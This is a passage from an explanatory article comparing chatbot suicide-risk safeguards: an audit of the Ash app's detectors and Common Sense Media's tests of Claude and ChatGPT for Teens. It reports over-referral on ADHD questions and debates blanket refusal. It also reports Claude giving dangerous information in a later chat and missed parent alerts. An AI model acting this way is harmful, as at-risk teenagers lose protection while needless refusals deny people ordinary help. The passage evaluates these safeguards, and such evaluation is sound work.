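Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three conversations without crisis resources out of the 800 that the judge flagged. But most of those 800 were conversations that the classifier had already caught or that clinicians found harmless. The chatbot failed to give resources in 3.75% of the 80 true cases that the classifier missed.

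All three cases that the audit counted as failures involved NSSI. In one, the user made an ambiguous remark at the end. In another, the chatbot got the user to commit to contacting someone but offered no helpline. In the third, it calmed the user without giving resources, and the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone. This is the only one of the 80 cases for which the article reports how the user felt afterwards.

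To check the judge, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the judge's or classifier's results. They confirmed suicidal ideation or NSSI in six. The judge had flagged all six and five others, for a specificity of 99.2% and a PPV of 54.5%. At a base rate of 0.15%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 15%. Ash's judge has a higher PPV because people raise these problems more often with a mental health app than with a general chatbot.

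The chatbot gave crisis resources in all six cases, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 54% to 100%.

The audit was also designed to find missed cases rather than needless referrals, so a chatbot that recommended a helpline to everyone would score perfectly. Ash gives few direct answers even to low-risk questions about suicide, so general caution may explain part of its good record.

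Slingshot AI employed four of the six authors and helped fund the research of a fifth. The sample included only people who had agreed to share their data, and they may trust Ash more than other users do. Even so, Slingshot AI's audit gives much more information about its detectors than OpenAI's post on safety summaries or Anthropic's post on the Claude classifier gives about theirs.

### Common Sense Media's tests of Claude

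Common Sense Media tested Claude with accounts that posed as users aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. Its report, *Claude*, covers Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, and found that Claude used context well within a conversation. Claude tended to remember earlier signs of distress when a user later asked something that looked innocent, and it kept pointing users toward crisis resources when they pushed back or changed the subject.

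Much of this caution did not carry over to the next conversation, even with Claude's memory features on. Claude refused to give a tester dangerous information after the tester showed signs of suicidal ideation, but provided it in a later chat. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to prevent this. Refusing to give such information to anyone would also prevent it, without any memory of the user, but the rule would affect people with ordinary reasons for asking.

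Common Sense Media recommends that teenagers not use Claude for mental health support. One of its complaints is that Claude asks follow-up questions in most exchanges, when a teenager in crisis needs a quick handoff to a person. It later made the opposite complaint about ChatGPT. The two complaints are consistent if the purpose of the question matters. "Are you safe right now?" helps establish the risk, while an open-ended question may just prolong the chat.

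### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17, on August 18, 2026. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again after the launch. Before seeing the replies, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. The table shows what ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts included.

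| Reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The rate of hotline referrals fell most for depression, from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, while the share of replies with any resource stayed at 88%. ChatGPT therefore still offered no resource in about one in eight replies to suicide or self-harm prompts that warranted one. An earlier assessment by Common Sense Media (2025) similarly found that leading chatbots had improved on explicit suicide and self-harm content but often failed to recognize other conditions.

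Clinical reviewers judged much of what ChatGPT wrote to be sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. But the share of its replies that contained a question fell from nearly all to 13%, and many of the questions it stopped asking had been safety checks. Without those checks, ChatGPT has less evidence for estimating risk.

ChatGPT also agreed to remove a tester's disclosures from its memory after the tester described several signs of psychosis and then said it had all been a joke. It still recommended speaking to an adult. A system that infers risk shouldn't treat a retraction as proof that there was never any danger.

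Common Sense Media also reports excessive referrals. ChatGPT offered a resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which warranted a crisis resource. This may be less of a fault than it seems, because the assessment counts a suggestion to see a doctor as a resource, and that is sensible advice for a teenager with questions about ADHD.

The most worrying result is that no parent account received an alert when testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The testers had opened more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account, and these discussions lasted between five minutes and an hour.

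Two older test accounts triggered four alerts. Before the launch, one account sent 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource. Its linked parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, the other account sent 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a resource. Its parent also received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the subject.

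Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. If so, OpenAI has built a form of conversation-level risk inference that requires far too much evidence. An explicit statement of suicidal intent should justify a human review, even if the user has never mentioned suicide before.

Something other than account history may explain the missing alerts. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and some of the new accounts had not been linked that long. Others had, so the delay can't explain every missing alert. The new accounts were also on the free tier, while the accounts that triggered alerts were paid. A cleaner test would use accounts of the same type, all linked for at least a day, and vary only their history.

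OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, which weakens the before-and-after comparison. Common Sense Media acknowledges this and says it did not calculate how well its raters agreed. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests did not reflect how its teen safeguards work.

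### No trial of blocking against inference

None of these results comes from a trial comparing topic blocking with risk inference in the same product. None of these companies or testers followed users to find out whether they later attempted suicide, sought help or felt better.

Stamatis and colleagues say they evaluated safety behavior, not clinical benefit. They cite early findings that Ash reduced distress in some contexts, but those findings come from an observational study of existing users. People often start using such an app when they feel especially bad and would have improved anyway. The researchers call for rigorous studies of how safety measures affect users' engagement and willingness to seek help.

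If 0.01% of users died by suicide each year, a trial with suicide deaths as its outcome would need about 3.5 million users in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction. ChatGPT has enough users, but OpenAI would also have to learn which of them had died. A trial could be far smaller if researchers enrolled only consenting users who had disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked them over the following days about those thoughts and whether they had contacted anyone.

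OpenAI already compares versions of ChatGPT by testing them on its users. During Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT interrupted a conversation about worsening signs of psychosis to ask the tester which of two replies they preferred.
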